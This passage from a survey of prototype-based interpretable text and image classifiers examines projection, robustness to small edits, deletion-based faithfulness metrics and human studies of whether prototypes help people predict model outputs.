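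Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that ProtoTEx loses accuracy after projection because it doesn't assign its prototypes to classes. A prototype's nearest training example may then belong to the wrong class, so projecting onto it can change what the prototype stands for. ProSeNet doesn't assign classes either, but it resumes training after each projection, so the encoder and weights can adapt. ProtoPNet refits its final weights after projection. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe no such step, and adding one might recover some of the lost accuracy.

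The ProtoTEx experiment applied both parts of the repair together, so it can't separate their effects. ProtoPatient allows a cleaner comparison because it has one prototype per class and no learned final weights, so only projection could affect its predictions. Its average accuracy did not fall with projection.

The accuracy changes are also indirect evidence of how well the displayed texts represented the original prototypes. If replacing the prototypes with the embeddings of their displayed texts barely affects accuracy, the texts were probably reasonable stand-ins, as seems to be the case for proto-lm on most tasks. The displayed texts may have been poor stand-ins for ProtoTEx on RTE. But two models with equal accuracy can still disagree on individual inputs, so the researchers would need to compare predictions one by one to confirm that the texts were good stand-ins.

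Projection also needs enough examples. When proto-lm had many prototypes and only a small part of the training data to choose from, its accuracy generally dropped considerably. The researchers think the prototypes became less distinct because they came from the same few texts.

### What does the encoder count as similar?

Even if a model displays the right texts in the right order with the correct contributions, the user still doesn't know why the encoder placed the input near a particular prototype. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) were among the first to test this link between input and prototype, in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They argued that a prototype explanation makes sense to people only if the model treats two things as similar exactly when a person would, and showed that this condition can fail in both directions in ProtoPNet, the bird classifier.

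In the first experiment, the researchers began with a photograph in which the model had matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They added noise that was too faint for people to notice and calculated to move the match elsewhere. The model then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than before, and still identified the species correctly.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this attack on 200 photographs for each of two encoders. They counted an attack as successful if it moved at least one of the five strongest matches, and it succeeded on 99.5% and 93.0% of the photographs for the two encoders. Training the models on noisy images reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

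The explanation was still faithful in a narrow sense, because the model did match the head prototype to the stomach. But the assumption that matched parts look alike failed. The attack requires full access to the model and deliberate effort, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches.

The second experiment is more worrying because it could happen by accident. The researchers compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. People barely notice the difference, but the models learned to use the traces of compression to recognise those species. Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs followed the same pattern, and 45% to 50% when none were compressed. The similarity scores of the strongest matches also fell sharply.

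The explanations displayed parts of birds, as usual, although the compression had contributed heavily to the scores. The same could happen if a hospital used a different scanner for its sickest patients. With text, negative reviews might come from a website that formats punctuation differently. The prototypes would look like ordinary complaints, so a user would have no reason to suspect that punctuation had affected the scores.

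This problem is easier to reduce than the first. Hoffmann and colleagues trained new models in which every photograph had a 50% chance of compression. The similarity scores became much more stable, though not completely stable. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76% to 78%, about the same as for models trained on normal photographs. But developers can use this remedy only if they already suspect compression, and the prototypes don't help them discover it.

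In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) built a bird classifier that used pictures of cars as its prototypes and was still 85% accurate.

One response is to explain the similarity score itself. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) measure how much colour, shape, texture, contrast and saturation affect each match. A user can then learn, for instance, that a prototype of a red wing responds mainly to its colour. These explanations are most useful for prototypes that people would otherwise misread.

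Text has no equally obvious list of properties, but individual words can be tested. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, remove words from a review one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal lowers the similarity score most. They stop after ten words, then display the smallest group that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop. They do the same for the prototype, so the user sees which words in each text most affected the score.

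In ProSeNet's examples, people chose the coloured phrases, whereas here the model's scores determine them. When Fanconi and colleagues removed the selected words from film reviews, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for an older model that selects words. The method still doesn't show how the encoder combines the words, and the researchers acknowledge that the encoder remains a black box. The method also assumes that removing ten words is enough to erase any similarity, which is plausible for a one-sentence review but doubtful for a long one.

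### Do small changes to a text disturb the match?

The closest equivalent to image noise in text is a small edit, such as a misspelling or a synonym substitution. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested whether prototype classifiers withstand such edits better than ordinary ones. They put a prototype layer on top of each of three pretrained transformers and used five automatic methods to look for edits that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

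When the attacks targeted each model directly, the prototype versions resisted better in every comparison, though they were still easy to fool. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, succeeded 100% of the time against BART and 73.1% against BART with prototypes.

Adding prototypes improved robustness less consistently when the researchers prepared the edited texts in advance by attacking other models. With the best settings, the prototype versions beat the ordinary ones in 93.7% of comparisons, but Sourati and colleagues chose those settings for their robustness from up to 270 combinations, which favours the prototype models. When they averaged over all the settings, the prototype versions won only 31.2% of comparisons. Training ordinary models on edited texts worked better than adding prototypes in 71.2% of cases.

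ProSeNet and many later models use a clustering term to keep a prototype near every input. In one result, a very strong version of this term made models easier to fool, so readability may conflict with robustness. Sourati and colleagues suggest that tight clustering leaves too little variety among the embeddings.

These figures concern predictions, and a prediction can survive an edit while its explanation changes. Sourati and colleagues give three examples from a model that sorts encyclopedia entries into categories such as "agent" (a person or organisation), "place" and "work":

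| Edit | Two main prototypes before | Two main prototypes after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diocese" becomes "bishop" | Place, place | The same two | Stays "place" |
| A professor becomes a poet and scholar | Agent, agent | Agent, work | Stays "agent" |
| "Saint" becomes "street" | Agent, agent | Place, place | Changes from "agent" to "place" |

In the third example, the prototypes help explain the mistake, because the edited entry now matches prototypes of places. In the second example, the prediction stays the same, but one of the two main prototypes now comes from another category. The new match makes some sense, since poets write works. Still, two users with nearly identical entries would see different reasons for the same answer.

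Three examples can't show how common this is. To repeat the bird experiment on text, a researcher would find small edits that preserve both the meaning and the prediction, then count how often the main prototypes change. Sourati and colleagues didn't do this, and their results may not apply to ProSeNet's LSTM because they tested transformers. Ming and Qu caution that ProSeNet matches texts by a distance the LSTM learns, not by strict pattern matching.

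### Is a faithful last step worth having?

Defenders of prototype models can reply that these models were never promised to explain the encoder. Li and colleagues wrote that their digit classifier was not a full solution to the problem of accountability. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey co-written by Rudin, describes ProtoPNet as identifying a sparrow because "(the network thinks that)" its head looks like a prototypical head, and so concedes that the resemblance is the model's own judgement. Saralajew and colleagues, who are more critical, would call such a model "partially interpretable" at best, and only if its final layer is well designed. On this view, an exact account of the last step is still better than none. Chen and colleagues made the stronger claim that ProtoPNet offers a level of interpretability absent from other interpretable deep models.

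The modest version of this reply is reasonable, but exact arithmetic in the last step is not unique to prototype models. An ordinary LSTM classifier also computes its class scores as weighted sums of the numbers in its last hidden state, so anyone can list each number's contribution. That list is unhelpful because the numbers have no readable meaning. Prototypes improve on it only if a high similarity to "service is really slow" means roughly what a reader would expect. The value of the faithful last step therefore depends on the encoder, which that step does not explain.

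How much such a departure matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer investigating why the model classified a crow as a raven can trace the error to the weight of the beak prototype, try changing it, and test the change on other photographs without understanding the encoder. But a doctor deciding whether to trust a single diagnosis needs to know that the match reflects the disease and not the scanner, and the similarity score doesn't show that.

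Some designs leave less of the computation unexplained. SCNpro's embeddings depend on only a few neighbouring words, so the rest of the review cannot affect a match. An automaton can describe every transition in some small recurrent networks with discrete states. ProtoryNet leaves more unexplained because it passes its matches to an LSTM, which makes even the last step unreadable.

Correcting the display is easier. ProSeNet's explanations would be more faithful, with no change to its predictions, if they ranked prototypes by the difference each makes between classes, reported the total contribution of the prototypes left out, and printed only the words that the model uses. Projection is worth adding to models that lack it, as long as developers check the accuracy on each task and retrain the final layer if accuracy falls.

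## What happens to predictions when the cited evidence is removed?

Even when a model displays the right prototypes in the right order, a user may want proof that its prediction depended on them. A deletion test removes the cited evidence to check whether the prediction changes.

In a prototype model, researchers can remove either a prototype from the final layer or words from the input. Removing a prototype tests only the last step of the computation, while removing words also tests the encoder.

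### Three ways to score a deletion

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used measures for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the evidence is removed:

comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the evidence

Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's predicted probability falls when the words highlighted as evidence are removed, so a higher score is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model gives it a 70% probability of being positive, and 40% after the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A negative score means that the model became more confident without those words.

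Sufficiency tests the opposite case, in which the model receives only the evidence:

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the evidence alone

If the highlighted words alone gave a probability of 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. Lower is better, because a low score means the evidence is enough to support the prediction.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the original predicted probability as the evidence is removed piece by piece, starting with the most important. If the two prototypes in ProSeNet's explanation for the pizza review were the only ones in the model, the probability of "negative" would fall from 86% to 58% without the first prototype and to 50% without either. The drops would be 0.27 and 0.36, so the AOPC would be about 0.31.

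The names overlap, since some papers use "comprehensiveness" for the averaged version too. DeYoung and colleagues offer their measures only as a starting point.

### Removing prototypes from ProSeNet

Zhang and colleagues used AOPC to compare SESM, their word-selecting model, with ProSeNet and an attention model called SAN. For text, they also compared it with SelfExplain, which works with phrases. For ProSeNet they removed whole prototypes, and for SESM they removed the selected parts of the input.

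| Task | SAN (attention) | ProSeNet | SelfExplain | SESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.176 | 0.186 | not applicable | 0.232 |
| Proteins | 0.130 | 0.092 | not applicable | 0.135 |
| Yelp, two classes | 0.363 | 0.375 | 0.379 | 0.480 |
| Yelp, five classes | 0.257 | 0.222 | 0.268 | 0.336 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.267 | 0.208 | 0.287 | 0.412 |

SESM has the highest score on all five tasks. ProSeNet scores slightly higher than the attention model on heartbeats and two-class Yelp, and lower by a wider margin on the other three. The scores are averages of ten training runs, but the tables don't include margins of error, so ProSeNet's leads of about 0.01 may be due to chance.

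These scores are not a reliable ranking of faithfulness, partly because the test used Zhang and colleagues' reimplementation of ProSeNet, and the original might have scored differently.

The drop also depends on the model's initial confidence, since a predicted probability of 0.6 can fall by at most 0.6. ProSeNet was less accurate than the attention model on proteins (48.9% against 51.7%) and on sentence pairs (74.1% against 79.6%). It was probably less confident too, so its probabilities would have had less room to fall. This can't explain the gap on five-class Yelp, where the two models were equally accurate.

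The removed pieces also differ in size. On heartbeats, ProSeNet had 30 prototypes and SESM had eight selectors, so removing one piece removes a larger share of SESM's evidence on average. The models also behave differently when no evidence is left. In ProSeNet's published design, a two-class model without any prototypes gives both classes 50%, so the drop can exceed 0.5 only while the remaining prototypes favour the other class. SESM passes what remains to a further network, which could produce almost any probability. ProSeNet's drop of 0.375 on two-class Yelp may therefore be closer to its limit than it looks.

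The test also adds little to what we already know about ProSeNet. Its final layer adds up the prototypes' contributions, so anyone with the full list can calculate the effect of removing a prototype without running the test. In a two-class model, removing prototypes in order of the difference each makes between the classes always gives the highest AOPC the model can reach. With that order, a low score means only that the decision depended on many prototypes. Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the prototypes are significant and have little redundancy, which is closer to what the test measures than faithfulness is.

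### Why concentrated evidence scores higher

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using two tiny models. Each outputs 1.0, the weighted sum of four inputs that all equal 1. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. A list of these contributions is a perfectly faithful explanation of either model. But as the inputs are removed in order, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one input.

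The same thing happens in a real prototype model. Fanconi and colleagues trained a film review classifier with ten prototypes per class, then retrained it without individual training terms. They measured accuracy after removing the top prototypes for each review:

| Training | None removed | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 82.5% | 80.2% | 62.2% | 27.9% |
| Without the clustering term | 82.6% | 58.0% | 38.9% | 29.6% |
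| Without the term that keeps prototypes near real examples | 83.0% | 82.7% | 78.8% | 57.2% |

Accuracy can fall well below 50% because the prototypes that remain tend to support the wrong class. All three versions are about equally accurate, and their lists of contributions are equally faithful because each version calculates its predictions as a weighted sum. But removing one prototype lowers the second version's accuracy by 24.5 points and the third's by only 0.3. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the version without the clustering term may rely on many prototypes, but the steep drop suggests that it relies on few.

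Relying on few prototypes can still be a virtue, because a user has less to read. Edin and colleagues recommend measuring it separately. They also propose rescaling AOPC for each model and input:

normalised AOPC = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling scores to account for this difference often changed which model looked most faithful, but rarely changed how explanation methods ranked within one model. Rescaling therefore matters most for comparisons between models, such as Zhang and colleagues'. Finding the limits of the score for text takes a long search over possible deletion orders, but for a two-class ProSeNet it only requires sorting the prototypes.

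### Removing the words behind a match

Fanconi and colleagues' test of their highlighted words covers more of the model, because it removes words from the input. They chose the words by their effect on a review's similarity to the three prototypes that contributed most to the prediction. The older model in their comparison is recurrent, with one network that selects words and a second that classifies the review from those words alone. The scores are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

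| Model | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | 52.9 (51.8 to 54.1) | 2.6 (1.6 to 3.5) | 82.7% |
| Older recurrent model | 19.1 (18.2 to 20.0) | 5.8 (5.1 to 6.6) | 73.8% |

The gap in comprehensiveness is far too large to be chance, but the prototype model's words had an advantage. The method finds them by deletion, and lower similarity to these prototypes also weakens the predicted class, so the method comes close to optimising the score the test measures.

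Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show how much this can help. They searched directly for the ranking of words that gave the best deletion scores on short film reviews. Their explanations had an average comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for the best of five standard methods and 0.218 for a random ranking. They consider the search legitimate because their explanations also did well on other tests, and they argue that if a deletion score really measures quality, it makes sense to search for the explanation that maximises it. That is a reasonable defence of Fanconi's method as a way of finding influential words, but the comparison with the older model is still unfair because that model never chose its words this way.

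The older model has another disadvantage in the deletion test. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Suppose the model selects "great" and classifies the review from that word alone. When the test deletes "great," the model can select "superb" and reach the same answer. Comprehensiveness would be close to zero even though the explanation was correct. DeYoung and colleagues consider models of this type faithful by construction and don't report deletion scores for them.

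The sufficiency result is odd for the same reason. If the second network receives only the selected words, giving it those words again should leave the probability unchanged, and the score should be zero. The reported score of 5.8 points suggests that the first network ran again on the shortened review and dropped more words.

Fanconi and colleagues also don't report how many words each method removed, and longer selections usually cause larger drops. Deleting the same number of random words would provide a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues made a similar comparison for a recurrent model with a pretrained encoder. On film reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, words chosen by attention 0.129, and words chosen by LIME, a popular post hoc method, 0.187. The 52.9-point drop is strong evidence that the highlighted words matter, but without such a baseline it is hard to tell how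 much better they are than another selection.

### A prototype model that imitates a language model

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) uses prototypes to explain the classifications of a large language model, which has no prototypes of its own. Its system, ProtoSurE, trains a separate prototype model to reproduce those classifications. The prototype model learns from texts and the language model's own labels, so training doesn't require the correct labels.

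ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and compares each one with its prototypes. It multiplies the similarities by class weights and adds up the results, without a recurrent network. One example is a hotel review that praises the room, the staff and the breakfast:

| Closest prototype | Similarity score | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
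| Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The total for "positive" is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for "negative", so ProtoSurE labels the review positive.

Wei and colleagues used seven measures. The first, which they call accuracy, is how often ProtoSurE and the language model give the same label. The others test the explanations, and the rivals are four post hoc methods that score individual words. Wei and colleagues combined those word scores into sentence scores. These are averages over three open language models and four datasets:

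| Measure | Better if | ProtoSurE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the language model | higher | 89.0% | not applicable |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.175 | 0.138 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.130 | 0.151 |
| Share of sentences to remove before the label changes | lower | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| How often removing the top sentence changes the label | higher | 16.5% | 13.2% |
| Correlation between a sentence's importance and the effect of deleting it | higher | 0.100 | 0.092 |
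| Correlation between adding sentences in order of importance and rising confidence | higher | 0.335 | 0.327 |

Two of these figures differ from the published averages of 87.4% for agreement and 0.192 for comprehensiveness. The individual results in the same table average 89.0% and 0.175.

ProtoSurE has the best average on every measure, but it does not have the best result in every test, and most of its leads are small. Removing the sentence it ranks first still leaves the language model's label unchanged about five times out of six. This may be partly because a hotel review often praises several things, so the remaining sentences support the same label. But a correlation of 0.100 means that the importance scores hardly predict the effect of deleting a sentence.

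Occlusion, a much simpler method, would do better on that measure. It deletes one piece of the input at a time and records the change in the prediction, and Zhou and Shah prove that this gives a perfect correlation by definition. Occlusion was one of the four competing methods but scored only 0.092, presumably because it deleted words while the test deleted sentences. Deleting each sentence in turn would have given a score of 1.

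The results are weaker still for GPT-4o-mini, a closed model tested only on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness was 0.005, so removing the evidence it cited lowered the model's confidence by half a percentage point on average. The correlation between importance and effect was −0.239, so sentences ranked as more important tended to have less effect. The paper presents these results as showing that ProtoSurE is more faithful than its rivals, because they scored even lower.

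ProSeNet uses its prototypes to calculate its output. The language model never uses ProtoSurE's prototypes, so deleting one would change ProtoSurE's answer but not the language model's. ProtoSurE and the language model can also agree for different reasons, as in Rudin's example of an explanation that used race to reproduce the outputs of a model that didn't use it. When they disagree, ProtoSurE's explanation is for a label that the language model didn't give. They disagreed on about 30% of texts with one small language model on DBPedia, the topic dataset, but on less than 2% of hotel reviews with two larger ones.

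Wei and colleagues gave ProtoSurE scores for how much each word influenced the language model, to make the imitation closer, but agreement rose by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Imitation does have practical advantages. Trained on only 128 texts, ProtoSurE agreed with one language model on 96.5% of hotel reviews, and it can be applied to a model that would be impractical to rebuild around prototypes. But deletion tests on the original model are far more necessary for an imitation than for ProSeNet's final layer, because no arithmetic connects the imitation's explanation to the original's output.

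### Deleted text is unlike real text

A model trained on whole reviews has never learned to classify a review with its main words missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If a test replaces the word with a blank marker that never appeared in training, the model's answer depends largely on its random starting weights and other chance factors in training. The measured drop therefore partly reflects those factors too.

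Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion did cause the change in that particular model's output, but they argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. They therefore added copies of the training texts, with most of the words randomly removed, to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points, but deletion scores changed much more. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Much of the original score may have come from the model's reaction to strange text.

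Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness. They gave a film review classifier a detector that identifies whether a review is whole, contains only the highlighted words, or is missing them. Whole reviews go to the original classifier. When the highlighted words are missing, the system assigns almost no confidence to the original label. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for words chosen by attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random words, although the predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same. A high comprehensiveness score therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation, although ordinary models don't contain such a detector.

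Removing a prototype from ProSeNet largely avoids this problem, because the final layer is a fixed sum and has no learned response to missing pieces. But removal bypasses the encoder, so it can't show whether the match made sense. It also can't show that a prototype is readable. Ley and colleagues found that removing PRISM's prototypes did almost as much damage when they were unreadable as when they were readable.

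Deleting words or parts of an image can show that a prediction depends on them, at least for that way of deleting them, but it can't always show which of their properties matters. In Hoffmann's experiment, a bird classifier had learned to use traces of image compression. Deleting the bird's head would also delete the traces in that part of the photograph, so the prediction could change and an explanation that cites the head would pass the test.

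## Do prototypes help people understand and predict the model?

A model can pass a deletion test without anyone reading its explanation, so testing whether prototypes help people requires human participants. Researchers have run two main kinds of study. In agreement studies, participants choose the prototype they think best matches an input, and researchers compare that choice with the model's. In prediction studies, participants guess the model's output, which measures its simulatability.

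A person can recognize that a prototype resembles an input and still be bad at predicting the model's output. For example, someone may agree that the prototype "service is really slow" resembles a new complaint, yet not know what the model will do with a review that praises the food and complains about the price.

### Agreement with ProSeNet's matches

Ming and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to test whether people agreed with ProSeNet's similarity scores. Each question showed a short restaurant review and three of ProSeNet's prototypes, one with the highest similarity score and two chosen at random. Participants picked the prototype whose sentiment was most similar to the review's, or answered "None of the above".

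The researchers wrote 70 questions, collected 20 responses to each, and treated the most popular answer as correct. They then dropped people who failed more than one quality check or gave the popular answer less than half the time, which left about 12 valid responses per question. After editing 18 prototypes in response to the first round, they ran the test again.

| Round | Model's match was the popular choice | Individual people made the popular choice |
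|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| After editing | 68.2% | 69.8% |

Picking one of the three prototypes at random would match the most popular choice about a third of the time. ProSeNet matched it much more often, so its similarity scores are clearly related to what people consider similar.

The comparison between the model and individual people is less informative. Each person's vote helped decide the correct answer, and the researchers had removed the people who agreed least with the others, so the human figures are too high. The model's figures are probably too high as well, because they leave out every question on which "None of the above" won, and those questions likely include some of the model's worst matches.

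The evidence that editing improved agreement is weak. The gain of 6.4 percentage points is only four or five questions out of 70, and with so few questions, each of the model's figures has a margin of error of about 11 points. Ming and colleagues describe the increase as significant but report no statistical test. They also don't say whether the second round used new reviews. If it used the old ones, the participants were partly judging the same matches the researchers had just fixed.

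A disagreement doesn't always mean that the model chose badly. In the published sample question, all three prototypes are enthusiastic reviews, and a reasonable person could defend choosing any of them. In other questions, the random prototypes may have been complaints, which would make the answer obvious. Taking all three prototypes from the same class in every question would have tested whether people see more in a match than its general sentiment.

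Another way to measure agreement is to show people the model's match and ask them to judge it. Song and colleagues asked the medical students who evaluated their heart-trace model, "Is this a convincing match between the prototype and the test ECG?" The students could see the model's similarity score when they answered, and a high score may have made a match seem more convincing. The ProSeNet study was a stricter test because participants had to choose for themselves.

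### Finding errors in ProtoryNet

Hong and colleagues used the same kind of question to compare ProtoryNet with ProSeNet. They surveyed 111 people, 42 of whom described themselves as non-technical. The technical participants came from the researchers' institution, held at least a master's degree and knew recurrent networks well. The non-technical participants came from Mechanical Turk.

There were ten matching questions for each model. Both groups picked the model's match significantly more often for ProtoryNet than for ProSeNet. They also rated the choice as easier for ProtoryNet on a scale from 1 to 5, and this difference was clearer among the technical participants.

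Technical and non-technical people did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the models. The researchers conclude that non-technical users understand prototypes equally well, which goes too far because a survey of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, it is encouraging that people who knew nothing about recurrent networks could do the task.

The survey also tested whether participants could spot bad matches, a useful skill for developers. Participants learned how one of the two models works, saw three examples it had misclassified, and pointed out the prototype that seemed badly matched. They did better with ProtoryNet, but the difference was significant only for the technical group.

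However, the researchers decided among themselves which match was bad. They report that the participants' consensus later agreed with them, but this shows only that people agree on which match looks wrong, not that this match caused the misclassification. ProtoryNet passes the matches through an LSTM, so a match that looks wrong may have little effect while one that looks sensible causes the error. The researchers could have checked by replacing the suspect match with a better one and running the LSTM again.

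In the earlier version of the paper, Hong and colleagues attribute ProtoryNet's advantage over ProSeNet in error-finding to its shorter prototypes. In the published version, they say instead that sentences are easier to compare than whole documents. Both explanations could be true, but the survey can't separate them. The advantage could also come from ProtoryNet's much larger, pretrained encoder, if it produces better matches.

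The published version, *ProtoryNet*, adds a second survey about whole trajectories. Participants read a review and chose the model's sequence of prototypes from four options. The survey used four reviews, all of them examples from the paper, including the "LOVE" review. After the researchers removed people who gave incomplete answers or spent less than a minute on the questions, 37 remained. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

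Some participants saw matches from a model with 15 prototypes and others from a model with 100. With fewer prototypes, the matches are looser but the options are more distinct, so it isn't obvious which version should be easier. Both groups were reconstructing the LSTM's input. The survey didn't ask them to predict the LSTM's output, and ProtoryNet's explanation doesn't show how the LSTM produces it.

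### Predicting the output of a recurrent model

Hase and Bansal ran the most careful prediction study of prototypes. They trained a bidirectional LSTM to classify single sentences from film reviews, then replaced its final layer with 40 prototypes for each of the two classes. Similarity falls with distance as in ProSeNet, but each class's score depends on only its closest prototype, so the model gives the input the class of the nearest prototype. The prototype model was 80.6% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the original LSTM. A second version, without a recurrent encoder, predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

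For each prediction, participants saw the closest prototype, the class score and up to six words or variables that most affected the match. They didn't see a prototype on its own, so the study can't show how much of any benefit came from the highlighted words.

The design has four controls that earlier studies lacked, at least in combination:

- The explained examples differ from the ones people have to predict, so an explanation can't give the answer away.
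- People first see the same examples without explanations, which provides a baseline.
- The model is right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so guessing the true label doesn't work.
- People have to answer every question, including those where the explanation seems irrelevant.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part a second time, with a different method and type of data. After exclusions, there were 39 tests with 2,166 responses.

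The study used both the forward test, on new inputs, and the counterfactual test, on altered ones. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples.

The study compared prototypes with four other kinds of explanation. LIME lists influential words with weights. Anchor lists words that nearly guarantee the same prediction. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would change the prediction, and the composite method combines these three with prototypes. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points. The two left columns group the responses by type of data, and the two right columns group the same responses by type of test.

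| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the changes for LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes on altered inputs (p = 0.032) are statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the prototype result runs from 1 to 18 points, so the true benefit could be large or negligible. About one of the table's 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction, even one covering only the five methods in its own column.

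The evidence about recurrent networks is even weaker, because the 9.5-point figure combines film reviews with income records. Hase and Bansal write that prototypes did well on altered inputs for both kinds of data, but they don't give separate figures. For film reviews overall, the gain was 3.7 points (p = 0.42), which is consistent with no effect. There were only about four tests for each combination of method and data.

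### Why did prototypes help with altered inputs but not with new ones?

Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. In the forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, and some said this was difficult.

The number of prototypes may also matter. The text model had 80, and 16 explanations can show at most 16 of them, so a student would often not have seen the prototype that decided the model's prediction for a new review. Letting people consult the complete list would be a fairer test of the claim that users can read a prototype model's reference cases in advance.

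Even the complete list of prototypes might not be enough for people to predict the model. In this model, anyone who knows the nearest prototype also knows the output, so the difficulty is in guessing which prototype the encoder will place nearest. If people can't do that, a transparent final layer won't help them.

One example from the counterfactual test shows how a prototype can help. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Its closest prototype was about another film that "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and the explanation highlighted "but" and "funny". The altered sentence, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", keeps both highlighted words and the move from criticism to mild praise, so a reader could infer that the prediction would stay positive, as it did. With prototypes or LIME, five of six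 responses were correct, up from three of six.

The model also gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The label changed to negative when the sentence became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." The closest prototype praised a first-time director for handling the sappier parts of a screenplay. The explanation highlighted no words and didn't indicate which edits would matter. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 responses were correct.

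A prototype gives a reason to expect the same prediction as long as the text resembles it, but it doesn't show how much the text can change before the prediction changes. That may be why the prototype worked better in the first example. Reporting accuracy separately for edits that changed the prediction and edits that didn't would test this.

The altered sentences are also odd, as the researchers acknowledge. A program produced them by swapping words for related ones, which led to phrases no reviewer would write, such as "devoid events". People may find a model's behaviour easier or harder to predict on edits that a person would make.

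### Ratings as a substitute for prediction

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On income records, prototypes received the lowest average rating of the five methods (4.20) and LIME the highest (5.36). Yet across both kinds of data, prototypes had the largest measured benefit on altered inputs.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people predicted correctly more often after explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income records. Neither range shows a clear relationship, but both are consistent with a modest one.

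### When the explanation contains the answer

Two transformer classifiers described earlier, ProtoTEx and proto-lm, also have prediction studies. In both, participants saw the explanation for the input whose output they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal's first control does not allow.

The ProtoTEx study used 20 news sentences, half of which the model had classified correctly. Participants saw each sentence with five training examples and judged whether the model had labelled it as propaganda. The examples were either the ones nearest to the five most influential prototypes or chosen at random. Participants were right 50% of the time with the prototype-based examples and 43.3% of the time with the random ones.

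But participants could also answer that they had no idea, and this accounts for the difference. They did so in 8% of cases with ProtoTEx's examples and 23.3% with random ones. Among the remaining answers, about 54% were right with ProtoTEx's examples and 56% with random ones, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The prototypes made people more willing to guess without making their guesses more accurate.

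Proto-lm's results look far better. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged 50 examples from each of two tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, and whether a text answers a question. The table shows how often their answers matched the model's output.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Five closest prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
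| Guided backpropagation | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Five random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |

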